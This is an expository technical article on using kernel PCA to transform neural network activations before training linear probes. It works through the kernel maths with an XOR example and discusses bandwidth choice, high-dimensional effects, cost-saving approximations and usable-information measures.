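# Kernel PCA before linear probing: when hidden structure in neural representations becomes recoverable

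## Probes, principal components and the question

Kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) gives data new coordinates that can follow curved patterns as well as straight ones. Linear probing tests whether a simple formula can read some property of an input, such as the grammaticality of a sentence, from the numbers inside a neural network. Researchers can pass these numbers through kernel PCA and then train the probe on the new coordinates, which may make a previously unreadable property readable. This result is harder to interpret than to obtain, because the new coordinates come from the analyst's transformation rather than from the network itself.

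### Activations and the linear probe

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Each result is the activation of one unit in the layer, and the results are passed to the next layer. A layer's activations for one input form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. In language models, this space often has thousands of dimensions. Language models work on tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own activation vector at each layer. The representation at a layer is the map from inputs to these vectors.

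Training a network means adjusting the weights in those sums. To study a trained network, researchers freeze it, which means they hold the weights fixed. They then run inputs through it and record the activations. Analyzing these recordings can't change the network.

A linear probe is a small model that researchers train on such recordings to predict a chosen property. For an activation vector h and a property with D possible values, the probe computes

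ŷ = softmax(Wh + b)

Here W is a matrix with one row of weights for each possible value, b is a list of D constants, and the softmax function turns the D scores into probabilities that add up to one. A yes-or-no property needs only a single weight vector w and a single constant b. The answer is "yes" wherever w·h + b is positive, so the border between the two answers is a flat surface through activation space. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and constants, to raise the probability of the correct labels.

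A probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training examples. Researchers therefore fit the probe on one part of the labelled data, use a second part to choose settings such as the layer, and report results on a third part not used for either. Decodability is how well a specified family of probes predicts a property on such held-out data.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to detect whether a sentence is grammatical. They took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and Project Gutenberg and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five consecutive words. They recorded a language model's activations at the last token of every sentence, trained the probe as a yes-or-no classifier on 80% of the data, and used the other 20% to choose the layer and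 the strength of the penalty on large weights. They then tested the probe on separate collections of sentences with human-made labels, where it distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the probability the model assigned to each sentence did.

The same English-trained probe also worked in other languages. With the model Gemma-2-9B, it scored a grammatical Swedish sentence higher than an ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for sentence probability and 50% for guessing. On matched pairs of Dutch sentences, probability did slightly better than the probe, at 86% to 84%. The probe also did worse than probability on pairs where both sentences were grammatical but one was implausible. This suggests that it had not just learned to detect odd sentences, since it should then have done well on those pairs too.

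Results like these show only that a property is linearly decodable. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, point out that later layers may never use the information a probe reads. They also warn that low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. The second possibility is the reason for trying a nonlinear method.

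For some purposes, decodability is enough. Google DeepMind runs probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini model to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and they add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Even for this purpose, probes must work on new data, which can be difficult. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones.

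### Why the first probes were linear

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method under its present name. They compared probes to thermometers because probes take measurements at many points in a network without disturbing it. The last layer of an image classifier like theirs is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the activations that feed it towards an arrangement in which flat boundaries can separate the classes. A linear probe at an earlier layer measures how well flat boundaries can already separate the classes there.

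Linearity also made the measurements easier to trust. Fitting a linear probe with the usual loss is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. A poor score then reflects the activations and the limits of linear boundaries rather than an unlucky training run. Probes with several layers lose this guarantee, and Alain and Bengio called it "premature" to start using them.

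A layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so it cannot contain more information about the correct label than that layer did. Probe scores still improved with depth, so they do not measure information in this sense. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

Some of that drop may have come from the probes receiving more inputs, since Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image and the number of channels grew from 256 to 2,048 with depth. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six successive blocks that all had 1,024 channels, so depth itself made a difference. They attributed this to the layers rearranging information into a form that a linear classifier can use. They illustrated it with a photograph of a lion beside the raw code of an image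 file. The code contains more information, but a person would need the photograph to recognize the lion in time to escape.

Alain and Bengio also probed another image network, Inception v3, in which one layer had 426,320 activations per image. This was far too many for a practical probe, so they kept a random 1,000 at each probed layer. They noted that reducing the number of dimensions also guards against overfitting. A more principled method than random selection already existed. Before the term "linear probe" was in use, Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011) had applied kernel PCA to each layer and then fitted a linear classifier, an analysis that Alain and Bengio cited as "a similar starting point".

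### Principal component analysis

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Given n activation vectors, the analyst subtracts their average h̄ from each, then finds the direction of greatest variance, the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. These directions u₁, u₂, … are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of activations varies together, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. Keeping the first d directions replaces every activation vector with d coordinates, uⱼ·(h − h̄). PCA does not use labels, so it would return the same directions for a set of sentences whether the analyst cared about grammar, sentiment or length. It will drop a direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences perfectly if the activations vary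 little along it. In a benchmark that Barez and colleagues cite, PCA did worse than most of the alternatives at detecting concepts in activations.

Ordinary PCA cannot give a linear probe any boundary that it lacked before. Suppose the probe puts weights v₁, …, v_d on the d coordinates. Its score is

v₁u₁·(h − h̄) + … + v_d u_d·(h − h̄) + b

which is again a weighted sum of the original activations plus a constant. Any benefit has to come from having fewer weights to fit, which can improve results on new data when labelled examples are scarce. Kernel PCA performs the same analysis after a fixed and usually nonlinear transformation of the activations, and there the argument no longer holds: a flat boundary in the new coordinates can be a curved one in the old.

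### The linear representation hypothesis

In its common form, the linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space, where a feature is a property of the input such as its sentiment or its language. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all the features that a network uses correspond to linear directions, from a weak version, in which some of them do. Curved boundaries would be of little use if the strong version were true.

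The distinction goes back to Smith (2024), *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, which worded it more loosely than Lee and colleagues do, with the strong version covering "all (or the vast majority of)" features and the weak version "some or many". A single well-established exception refutes the strong version as Lee and colleagues state it, and they list several, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Smith's strong version could survive a handful of exceptions, though Smith already regarded it as much more speculative than the weak one. Lee and colleagues object that almost nothing could refute the weak version, since a defender can always reply that the failed feature was not among the "some".

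They propose replacing the general claim with specific ones. A researcher should name the model, layer, feature, data and acceptable level of error, then ask whether any linear probe stays within that error. A linear probe can then test the hypothesis directly, one case at a time. In each case, a nonlinear readout might still do better.

There is a theoretical reason to think that it sometimes would, even where storage is perfectly linear. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate linear representation from linear accessibility. Under linear representation, the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

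h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

Linear accessibility also requires that for each feature i, some probe vector bᵢ approximately recovers the strength zᵢ as bᵢ·h. This product is the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all features j, so every other active feature disturbs the estimate unless bᵢ is nearly perpendicular to that feature's direction. Such a bᵢ is easy to find for two features in two dimensions, even if the feature directions are far from perpendicular, but some interference is unavoidable when there are many more features than dimensions.

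Garg and colleagues calculated how many units a layer needs for its features to be recoverable. If a layer stores m features and at most k of them are active for any one input, nonlinear decoding can recover them all with a number of units proportional to k log(m/k). Linear decoding to a fixed accuracy needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) units, so the requirement grows almost with the square of k. At layer sizes between these two requirements, a layer can hold every feature as a direction, but no set of linear probes can read them all accurately. A nonlinear step could help there, but the result doesn't show that kernel PCA is the right one. The decoder in the theorem uses the feature directions and relies on few features being active, whereas kernel PCA applies a general-purpose transformation to the activations alone.

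### Three questions about the nonlinear step

Kernel PCA can, in principle, help a linear probe recover properties it would otherwise miss. For example, if the activations for one class surround those for another, no flat boundary separates the two, but adding a coordinate that grows with distance from the centre makes them linearly separable. Whether a standard kernel can do this for the properties that real networks represent is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between an image classifier and a language model.

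Kernel PCA may discard a property that a linear probe could recover from the original activations, because it chooses its coordinates without labels, as ordinary PCA does, and analysts usually keep only the leading few. A fair comparison must therefore include the properties lost as well as those gained. A probe's failure after kernel PCA is weak evidence that the original activations lack the property.

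When kernel PCA improves a linear probe's accuracy, the gain may reflect the network or the analyst's tools. Barez and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for complex probes, where high accuracy may mean that the network encodes the property in a nonlinear form or that the probe computes it from other things the activations contain. The ambiguity applies here too, because kernel PCA followed by a linear probe is a nonlinear function of the activations. It is somewhat milder because kernel PCA does not use the labels. But the analyst still has to choose a kernel and its settings, and if they choose them by probe performance, the nonlinear part depends on the labels after all.

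The two readings are easy to confuse, as happened with a network trained on the board game Othello. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while linear probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Earlier researchers had recovered black and white from such a network with a nonlinear probe, which looked like evidence of a nonlinear representation. But a disc's colour follows from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A nonlinear probe can combine those two facts itself, so it could succeed even if the network did not encode colour. Whether a network encodes a piece of information or merely allows it to be calculated depends on one's view of representational content.

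Nonlinear layers can make classes easier for a linear probe to separate even before the network is trained. Alain and Bengio placed probes in a small network for recognising handwritten digits while its weights were still random. The probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the untrained layers, with the largest improvement at the first nonlinear function.

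## How kernel PCA computes new coordinates

Unlike ordinary PCA, kernel PCA can give a linear probe new boundaries, because it applies PCA to a longer list of numbers derived from the activations, such as their squares and products. Schölkopf, Smola and Müller (1998), in *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem*, showed how to do this without computing those numbers explicitly.

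### Kernels and feature maps

A feature map Φ turns an activation vector x into a new and usually longer vector Φ(x). For a layer with two units, one such map is

Φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂)

A flat boundary in these three numbers can be an ellipse or a hyperbola in the original plane. The difficulty is that the list is much longer in realistic cases. A layer with 4,096 units has 8,390,656 distinct squares and pairwise products. Schölkopf and colleagues count about ten billion products of five pixels in a 16 × 16 image.

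PCA, however, needs only the inner products between vectors, and these can be cheap to compute. For the map above,

Φ(x)·Φ(y) = x₁²y₁² + x₂²y₂² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂ = (x·y)²

so squaring the ordinary inner product gives the same number as building both long vectors and multiplying them. A function k(x, y) that equals Φ(x)·Φ(y) for some map Φ is a kernel, and the space that Φ maps into is the kernel's feature space. Not every measure of similarity qualifies. The table of its values on any set of points has to be symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues, since otherwise some squared lengths in the feature space would be negative.

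Most applications use either a polynomial kernel or an RBF kernel. The polynomial kernel (x·y + c)^p has features that are products of up to p coordinates, or of exactly p when c = 0. The RBF kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)) equals one when two points coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Its feature space has infinitely many dimensions, so no one can write out Φ(x) in full. With the plain inner product x·y as the kernel, kernel PCA reduces to ordinary PCA.

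### From the kernel matrix to the components

Kernel PCA starts with n training activations h₁, …, h_n and computes the n × n kernel matrix K, whose entry Kᵢⱼ is k(hᵢ, hⱼ). The size of K does not depend on the number of units in the layer.

Ordinary PCA subtracts the average vector before doing anything else. The average of the vectors Φ(hᵢ) may be impossible to write down, but the analyst can work out what subtracting it would do to every inner product:

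K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − rᵢ − rⱼ + r̄

Here rᵢ is the mean of row i and r̄ is the mean of the whole matrix. *A kernel Principal Component Analysis (kPCA) digest with a new backward mapping* (2020) describes this centring as best practice but not mandatory. Without it, the first component may mainly reflect where the average lies.

A component is a direction V in feature space along which the centred data vary as much as possible. Any part of V at right angles to all the training points would add no variance, so V must be a weighted sum of the centred training points, with weights α₁, …, α_n. This turns a search through a space of possibly infinite dimension into a search for n numbers. Putting the weighted sum into the PCA equation gives

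K̃α = λα

so the weights form an eigenvector of the centred kernel matrix, and λ is n times the variance along V. There can be up to n − 1 components with nonzero variance, which may be far more than the number of units. Ordinary PCA can never return more components than there are units.

The last step is to scale each eigenvector so that V has length one. The squared length of V is λ(α·α), and software usually returns eigenvectors u of length one, so the analyst sets α = u/√λ. Training activation i then has the coordinate √λ·uᵢ on this component, so components with larger eigenvalues spread the data more widely. A probe with a penalty on large weights makes less use of a coordinate with a small spread, because using it requires a large weight.

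### Projecting a new activation

A probe has to work on activations that played no part in finding the components. The coordinate of a new activation h on a component is

z(h) = α₁(k(h₁, h) − r₁) + … + α_n(k(h_n, h) − r_n)

The general centring formula has two further terms, but they are the same for every training point and cancel because the weights αᵢ sum to zero. Kernel PCA computes each coordinate by comparing the new activation with every training activation and adding up the similarities with fixed weights. A linear probe on d such coordinates is therefore also a weighted sum of similarities to the training set, plus a constant.

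The weights and row means come only from the training data. Running kernel PCA on all the data before splitting it would let the test activations influence the coordinates, so the probe's score would no longer measure performance on new data.

Kernel PCA has a formula for computing the coordinates of new points, which some other nonlinear methods lack. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) needed such a formula because they wanted to alter a language model's activations during text generation. They rejected t-SNE and UMAP, two popular methods for plotting high-dimensional data, because these place a given set of points by optimisation and have to run again when new points arrive. Raval and colleagues also had to convert coordinates back into an activation vector (a pre-image), which kernel PCA can often do only approximately.

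### Four points and three kernels

The exclusive-or (XOR) problem is small enough to work by hand. Four activations lie at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The label of each is the product of its coordinates, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the label +1 and the other two have −1.

No linear probe can separate the two positive corners from the two negative ones. The probe's score is w·h + b, and the two positive corners are exact opposites, so their scores add up to 2b. The scores of the two negative corners also add up to 2b. A successful probe would need the first sum to be positive and the second negative. Ordinary PCA doesn't help, because its two components are the original axes or a rotation of them.

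The kernel (x·y)² equals 4 when a corner is paired with itself or the opposite corner, and 0 when it is paired with either neighbour. Every row of K averages 2, so centring subtracts 2 from each entry. That leaves +2 for pairs of corners with the same label and −2 for pairs with different labels. The centred matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 8, and its eigenvector is the list of ±1 labels multiplied by ½. Each corner's new coordinate is therefore √8 · (±½) = ±√2, which equals √2·x₁x₂, and a probe with its threshold at zero gets every label right. The kernel's feature map also includes the squares x₁² and x₂², but these equal 1 at all four corners, so centring removes them and leaves only the product.

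The projection formula gives the same function at points other than the corners. A new activation at (0.5, −0.8) has a kernel value of 0.09 with each positive corner and 1.69 with each negative corner. The weights are ±1/(4√2), and the row means cancel because they are all equal. The coordinate is therefore (0.18 − 3.38)/(4√2) ≈ −0.57, which matches √2 · 0.5 · (−0.8).

This kernel does so well because, on these four points, it contains only the feature that the label depends on. An analyst who did not know the answer might use (x·y + 1)², which also includes the coordinates themselves. Its kernel matrix has 9 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else, and centring leaves three eigenvalues of 8, one each for √2·x₁, √2·x₂ and √2·x₁x₂. Because the eigenvalues are tied, the software may return any three perpendicular mixtures of these features. A probe that receives all three coordinates always succeeds,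 but with only one or two, the result depends on which mixtures the software returns. Changing the constant breaks the tie. For (x·y + c)², the coordinates x₁ and x₂ have eigenvalue 8c and the product has eigenvalue 8, so the product comes first when c is below 1 and last when c is above 1.

For the RBF kernel, let a = exp(−2/σ²), the kernel value of two neighbouring corners. Opposite corners have the value a². The centred matrix has eigenvalue 1 − a² for each of x₁ and x₂, and (1 − a)² for their product. Since 1 − a² = (1 − a)(1 + a) and 1 + a is larger than 1 − a, the product has the smallest of these eigenvalues and comes last at every bandwidth.

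With σ² = 2, the eigenvalues are 0.865, 0.865 and 0.400. The first two components reproduce the original square at a smaller size, with corners at (±0.465, ±0.465) or a rotation of these, so a linear probe on them still fails. The third component is +0.316 for the positive corners and −0.316 for the negative ones, so a linear probe given this component classifies every corner correctly. Without centring, a component for the average would come first, with an eigenvalue of 1.87, and the analyst would have to keep four components instead of three.

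| Kernel | Nonzero eigenvalues after centring | Place of the product x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x·y (ordinary PCA) | 4, 4 | absent |
| (x·y)² | 8 | the only component |
| (x·y + 1)² | 8, 8, 8 | tied with x₁ and x₂ |
| RBF with σ² = 2 | 0.865, 0.865, 0.400 | last |

All three nonlinear kernels make the label linearly readable, but only (x·y)² guarantees it to an analyst who keeps one component.

### Choosing the kernel and its bandwidth

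Raval and colleagues used polynomial kernels of degree 2 or 3 on language-model activations. They chose these over the RBF kernel because polynomial kernels capture the global shape of the data, while the RBF kernel concentrates on local structure. They also wanted few free parameters, hoping the result would generalise. They studied steering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations, so their results don't show which kernel works best for a probe.

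Polynomial and RBF kernels also behave differently far from the training data. At the point (5, 5), the kernel (x·y)² from the XOR example gives a coordinate of 35, while the third RBF component with σ² = 2 gives about 0.0003. The RBF coordinate is small because it depends on similarity to the training points, and a distant activation isn't similar to any of them. The polynomial coordinate keeps growing, so a few unusually large activations can dominate the components.

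The bandwidth σ determines how local the RBF kernel is. When σ is very small, each activation is similar only to itself. The kernel matrix approaches the identity matrix, so the components' eigenvalues become nearly equal and their order is meaningless. A probe given all n − 1 components can then fit any labels on the training set, even random ones. But new activations have kernel values close to zero with every training point, so they all receive nearly the same coordinates and the probe predicts the same label for all of them.

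When σ is very large, every entry of K approaches one. Centring removes the ones and leaves the small differences between entries. Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, proved that these differences, multiplied by σ², converge to the matrix that ordinary PCA uses, so kernel PCA with a very wide RBF kernel approximates ordinary PCA. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, write that very small and very large σ both lose all the relevant information. That is true of the limiting matrix, but when σ is large and finite, the centred matrix still contains the information that ordinary PCA uses.

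According to *Spectral properties of kernel matrices in the flat limit* (2019), the eigenvectors of a wide Gaussian kernel approach polynomials, grouped by degree. *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (2022) shows that the eigenvalues of successive groups are of order 1, ε², ε⁴ and so on, where ε shrinks as the bandwidth grows. Centring removes the constant, which has the largest eigenvalue, so the linear directions come first and products of two coordinates come next. The XOR eigenvalues follow this pattern. At σ = 10 they are 0.0392 for x₁ and x₂ and 0.00039 for their product, a ratio of 100 to 1.

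The bandwidth at which kernel PCA becomes close to ordinary PCA depends on the data. Alvarez measured this using eccentricity, the largest distance between any two data points divided by the median distance. In 30 public data sets, eccentricity ranged from 1.15 to over 1,800. The leading component began to approach its ordinary PCA counterpart when the bandwidth, in units of the median distance, roughly equaled the eccentricity. Lower-ranked components often needed larger bandwidths. None of these data sets consisted of network activations, but anyone can calculate the eccentricity of a set of activations before choosing σ. If σ, in the same units, is far above the eccentricity, a probe on the leading components is close to a probe on ordinary principal components, and its score provides little evidence about nonlinear structure.

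The default is the median rule, which sets σ from the median distance between pairs of points. Garreau and colleagues divide the median by √2 and note that some authors use the median itself. The median distance for the four XOR points is 2, so dividing by √2 gives σ² = 2, the value in the worked example. Using the median itself gives σ = 2, which lowers the product's share of the total variance from 19% to 11%. Neither version has much theoretical support. Garreau and colleagues describe the rule as a common first choice for methods that use no labels, including kernel PCA, because no principled alternative is available.

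A probing study has labels, so the analyst can try several multiples of the median distance and keep the one that scores best on validation data. Any method compared with kernel PCA should be tuned in the same way.

### How many components to keep

Analysts often keep enough components to cover a fixed share of the variance, such as 95%. In the XOR example with the RBF kernel, the product component accounts for (1 − a)/(3 + a) of the variance. This share drops below 5% once σ exceeds about 3.1, roughly 1.5 times the median distance. At larger σ, the 95% rule discards the only component the probe needs.

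The alternative is to try several numbers of components and choose among them using validation data. Schölkopf and colleagues trained a linear classifier on kernel principal components of the raw pixels in scanned handwritten digits. With a kernel based on products of four pixels, the test error was 8.5% with 32 components, 5.2% with 256 and 4.1% with 2,048. With ordinary PCA, it was 8.7% with 256 components, the maximum for 256-pixel images. Much of the benefit therefore came from lower-ranked components. Choosing the lowest of several test errors gives a slightly optimistic estimate, but this bias is too small to explain the trend.

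Keeping more components increases the risk of overfitting, because each adds a weight for the probe to fit. With n − 1 components, the probe can usually fit any labelling of the training data.

### What happens in high dimensions

Language-model activations have thousands of coordinates, and distances behave differently in so many dimensions than in a few. Suppose a layer has q units whose activations are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The squared distance between two activation vectors then averages 2q, with a standard deviation of √(8q). For two units, the standard deviation is as large as the average. For 4,096 units, it is 2.2% of the average, so all pairs of points are almost equally far apart.

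A bandwidth suited to two dimensions is far too small here. With σ² = 2, the typical kernel value between different activations would be exp(−2048), which a computer rounds to zero, so the kernel matrix would be the identity. The median rule avoids this by adapting to the dimension. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) estimates that this rule sets the squared bandwidth to about twice the total variance of the data. Evidence that much smaller values do badly comes from a related problem, testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) cites experiments in which such tests had little power when the bandwidth grew more slowly than the square root of the dimension.

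The median rule keeps the kernel matrix from collapsing to the identity but does not restore the contrast between near and far. If σ equals the median distance, nearly all the off-diagonal values in the 4,096-unit example are close to 0.61 (between 0.58 and 0.63), and the diagonal values are 1. Any structure has to come from the small differences among the off-diagonal values, and the exponential function is almost a straight line over such a narrow range.

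El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, worked out the consequence. The theorem lets the number of samples and the number of units grow in proportion, and assumes that the data are linear mixtures of independent random variables with no direction of outsized variance. The centred RBF matrix then approaches

K̃ ≈ A·G + B·I + C·ℓℓᵀ

where A, B and C are constants, G is the centred matrix of ordinary inner products, I is the identity matrix (also centred), and ℓ lists how far each activation's squared length is from the average. G is what ordinary PCA uses. The identity term raises all the eigenvalues equally and leaves their order alone. The only nonlinear term is the last one, which can add information about length. A product such as x₁x₂ leaves no visible trace, because it is one of millions of second-degree features and each has a tiny share of the variance.

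The polynomial kernel (1 + x·y/q)^p also becomes linear under similar assumptions. The kernel (x·y)², which solved XOR with a single component, has no linear term, so its matrix approaches a constant plus a multiple of the identity and contains no usable directions.

These results depend on noise making up most of the distance between points. Aishima (2026), in *Asymptotic analysis of the Gaussian kernel matrix for partially noisy data*, analysed a case where the signal grows with the number of units. Each data vector is a signal plus independent noise, and the bandwidth scales with the square root of the number of units. The noise then multiplies every off-diagonal entry of the RBF matrix by a constant c between 0 and 1, while the diagonal stays at 1. An eigenvalue μ of the noiseless matrix becomes cμ + 1 − c, and its eigenvector does not change.

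XOR illustrates both situations. Suppose half of a layer's units carry x₁ and the other half carry x₂, each with independent noise of variance 1. With σ² = q, Aishima's formula turns the eigenvalues 0.865, 0.865 and 0.400 into 0.950, 0.950 and 0.779. The product x₁x₂ is still the third component, and a probe can read it. Now suppose only two of 4,096 units carry x₁ and x₂, and the rest carry noise. The XOR pattern then contributes 4 or 8 to squared distances that average about 8,200 and vary by about 180, so it barely changes the kernel values.

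Real activations could resemble either the first case or the second. El Karoui cautioned that in the models behind the theorem, data vectors lie close to a sphere and are nearly perpendicular to one another, which may not be true of real data. A histogram of pairwise distances is a simple check. If nearly all the distances are within a few percent of each other, RBF components will probably add little to ordinary PCA components. If the distances vary widely, there may be nonlinear structure, but the spread alone doesn't show that there is.

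### The cost, and two ways to reduce it

Computing the kernel matrix's n² entries takes on the order of n²q multiplications, and a full eigendecomposition takes on the order of n³ steps. Wang and colleagues trained their grammaticality probe, which used no kernel, on about 80,000 activations. A kernel matrix for that many activations would have 6.4 billion entries and take up 51 gigabytes at standard double precision. Algorithms that find only the leading eigenvectors avoid the n³ steps but still require the matrix.

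Projecting new activations also takes a lot of computation. Each one requires n kernel values, one for each training point. With 80,000 training points and 4,096 units, that is over 300 million multiplications, compared with 4,096 for an ordinary yes-or-no linear probe. Schölkopf and colleagues computed the kernel matrix from only 3,000 of their training digits, then projected the others onto the resulting components. This is simple, but the digits left out have no influence on the directions.

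The Nyström method also uses a subset but lets all the data determine the directions. The analyst picks m landmark activations and computes the m × m kernel matrix K_m among them. For any activation h, let k_m(h) be the list of its kernel values with the landmarks. The new features are

φ(h) = K_m^(−1/2) k_m(h)

The inner product of two such vectors approximates the kernel value of the two activations, and is exact when either activation is a landmark. Ordinary PCA on these m features, over all n activations, therefore approximates kernel PCA. With 1,000 landmarks, the table for 80,000 activations shrinks from 51 gigabytes to 0.64, and a new activation needs 1,000 kernel values instead of 80,000. *Kernel PCA with the Nyström method* (2021) derives the coordinates of both training and new points, including the centring. Regions of activation space without landmarks will be poorly represented.

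Random Fourier features need no landmarks. They rely on the fact that the RBF kernel is an average of cosine waves with random directions and frequencies. The analyst draws m random vectors wⱼ, whose coordinates are normally distributed with variance 1/σ², and m random shifts bⱼ between 0 and 2π, and computes

zⱼ(h) = √(2/m)·cos(wⱼ·h + bⱼ)

The inner product of two of these feature vectors estimates the RBF kernel, so ordinary PCA on them again approximates kernel PCA. The method applies to kernels that depend only on the difference between two points, so in this form it does not work for polynomial kernels.

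The theory of these shortcuts developed first for kernel ridge regression, a method for predicting numbers. According to *Approximate Kernel PCA Using Random Features* (2017), approximate versions of that method can learn as fast as the exact one with fewer features than there are data points. Much less was known at the time about kernel PCA, and the paper examined how much statistical accuracy is lost when computation is reduced.

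High dimensions make the approximation harder. With 1,000 random features, the error in a typical kernel value is about 0.03. In the example with 4,096 independent units, the kernel values vary by only about 0.007, and reducing the error to that size would take roughly 16,000 features.

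## What kernel PCA can add to a linear probe

Kernel PCA computes its coordinates only from the activations, so it cannot give a probe any information about an input that the activations lack. But a particular probe may be able to use only part of the information in the activations, and kernel PCA can make more of it usable. In the XOR example, a linear probe could not recover the label from the original activations but recovered it perfectly from the kernel PCA coordinates.

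### Why processing cannot add information

Shannon's mutual information measures how far the activations reduce uncertainty about a label Y. The uncertainty is the entropy H(Y), which is one bit for a yes-or-no label with equally common answers. If H(Y | h) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor who knows the activation vector h, the mutual information is

I(h; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

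The data-processing inequality states that no function t can increase this quantity:

I(t(h); Y) ≤ I(h; Y)

The inequality holds because anyone who has h can compute t(h), so any prediction possible from t(h) is also possible from h. Kernel PCA is such a function t once its components have been computed from the training activations. The inequality holds for new activations even if the analyst used the training labels to choose the kernel.

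In the XOR example, the original activations and the single coordinate from the kernel (x·y)² both determine the label, so each contains one bit of information about it. But this kernel gives h and −h the same coordinate, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) become indistinguishable. If the property of interest were the sign of x₁, a linear probe could read it perfectly from the original activations, but after kernel PCA no probe, linear or nonlinear, could do better than guessing.

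Mutual information is a poor guide to what a probe will find. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) describe an earlier analysis in which Pimentel and colleagues used the data-processing inequality to show that, under mild conditions, a language model's activations contain exactly the same information about any linguistic property as the original sentence. By this measure there is no reason to probe the network, since an ideal predictor would do equally well with the text.

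### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal predictor with the best one from a limited family 𝒱, such as all linear probes. They started from the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text because unlimited computation could decrypt it. The plain text is still far more useful to any real reader.

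Let f[h](Y) be the probability that a predictor f gives to the correct label after receiving h. The remaining uncertainty for the family is the lowest average loss that any member can reach:

H_𝒱(Y | h) = inf over f in 𝒱 of the average of −log f[h](Y)

H_𝒱(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input and can only learn how common each label is. Usable information, which Xu and colleagues call predictive 𝒱-information, is the difference:

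I_𝒱(h → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | h)

The family 𝒱 must include predictors that ignore the input, so that usable information is never negative. A linear probe ignores the input when its weights are zero. If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information. If the label is a number and 𝒱 contains linear regressions with a fixed error variance, the formula gives the label's variance multiplied by R², the share of that variance explained.

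Researchers already minimise the loss in the formula when they train a probe, so a simple estimate is the loss from predicting the base rates minus the probe's loss on held-out data. This estimate tends to be too low, because the trained probe may not be the best in its family. It can also disagree with accuracy, which ignores the probe's confidence.

For XOR, the best linear probe on the original activations gives both labels a probability of one half at every corner. Its loss is one bit, the same as without any input, so the linearly usable information is zero. After kernel PCA with the kernel (x·y)², increasing the probe's single weight brings its loss arbitrarily close to zero. The linearly usable information is then one bit, which equals the mutual information between the original activations and the label.

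Processing can increase usable information because it changes which predictions a linear probe can make. A probe f on the processed activations t(h) is the function f(t(h)) of the original activations h, so applying t before training linear probes can change the family of functions being searched. If t is an invertible linear map, the family and the usable information stay the same. If t is ordinary PCA with some components dropped, the new family is a subset of the old one, so the linearly usable information can only fall or stay the same. Kernel PCA adds functions with curved boundaries and may remove some with flat ones, so the usable information can rise or fall.

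An analyst who wants the additions without the removals can give the probe both sets of numbers. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use a conditional version of the measure that fits this case. With z for the kernel PCA coordinates, it is

I_𝒱(z → Y | h) = H_𝒱(Y | h) − H_𝒱(Y | h, z)

Shannon's version of this quantity is always zero here because z is a function of h, but the linear version can be positive, and in the XOR example it is one bit. A probe on h and z together can still recover the sign of x₁, but it has more weights to fit, which matters when labelled examples are scarce.

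### When labelled examples are scarce

Usable information describes the best member of a family, which an analyst could identify with certainty only from unlimited data. Pimentel and Cotterell proposed a measure that depends on the data actually available. They model the probe as a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior over its possible weights and updates it on N labelled examples. The agent then predicts new labels once without the activations and once with them. Its Bayesian mutual information is the difference in average loss:

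I_θ(h → Y | data) = H_θ(Y | data) − H_θ(Y | h, data)

Both averages are over real examples rather than those the agent expects. An agent that drew wrong conclusions from a small sample can therefore have negative information, meaning that the activations made its predictions worse.

The data-processing inequality fails for this measure too. As N grows, under some technical conditions, the Bayesian quantity approaches the usable information for the family of predictors that the prior allows. Processing can therefore help the agent learn from fewer examples, a benefit that usable information does not measure.

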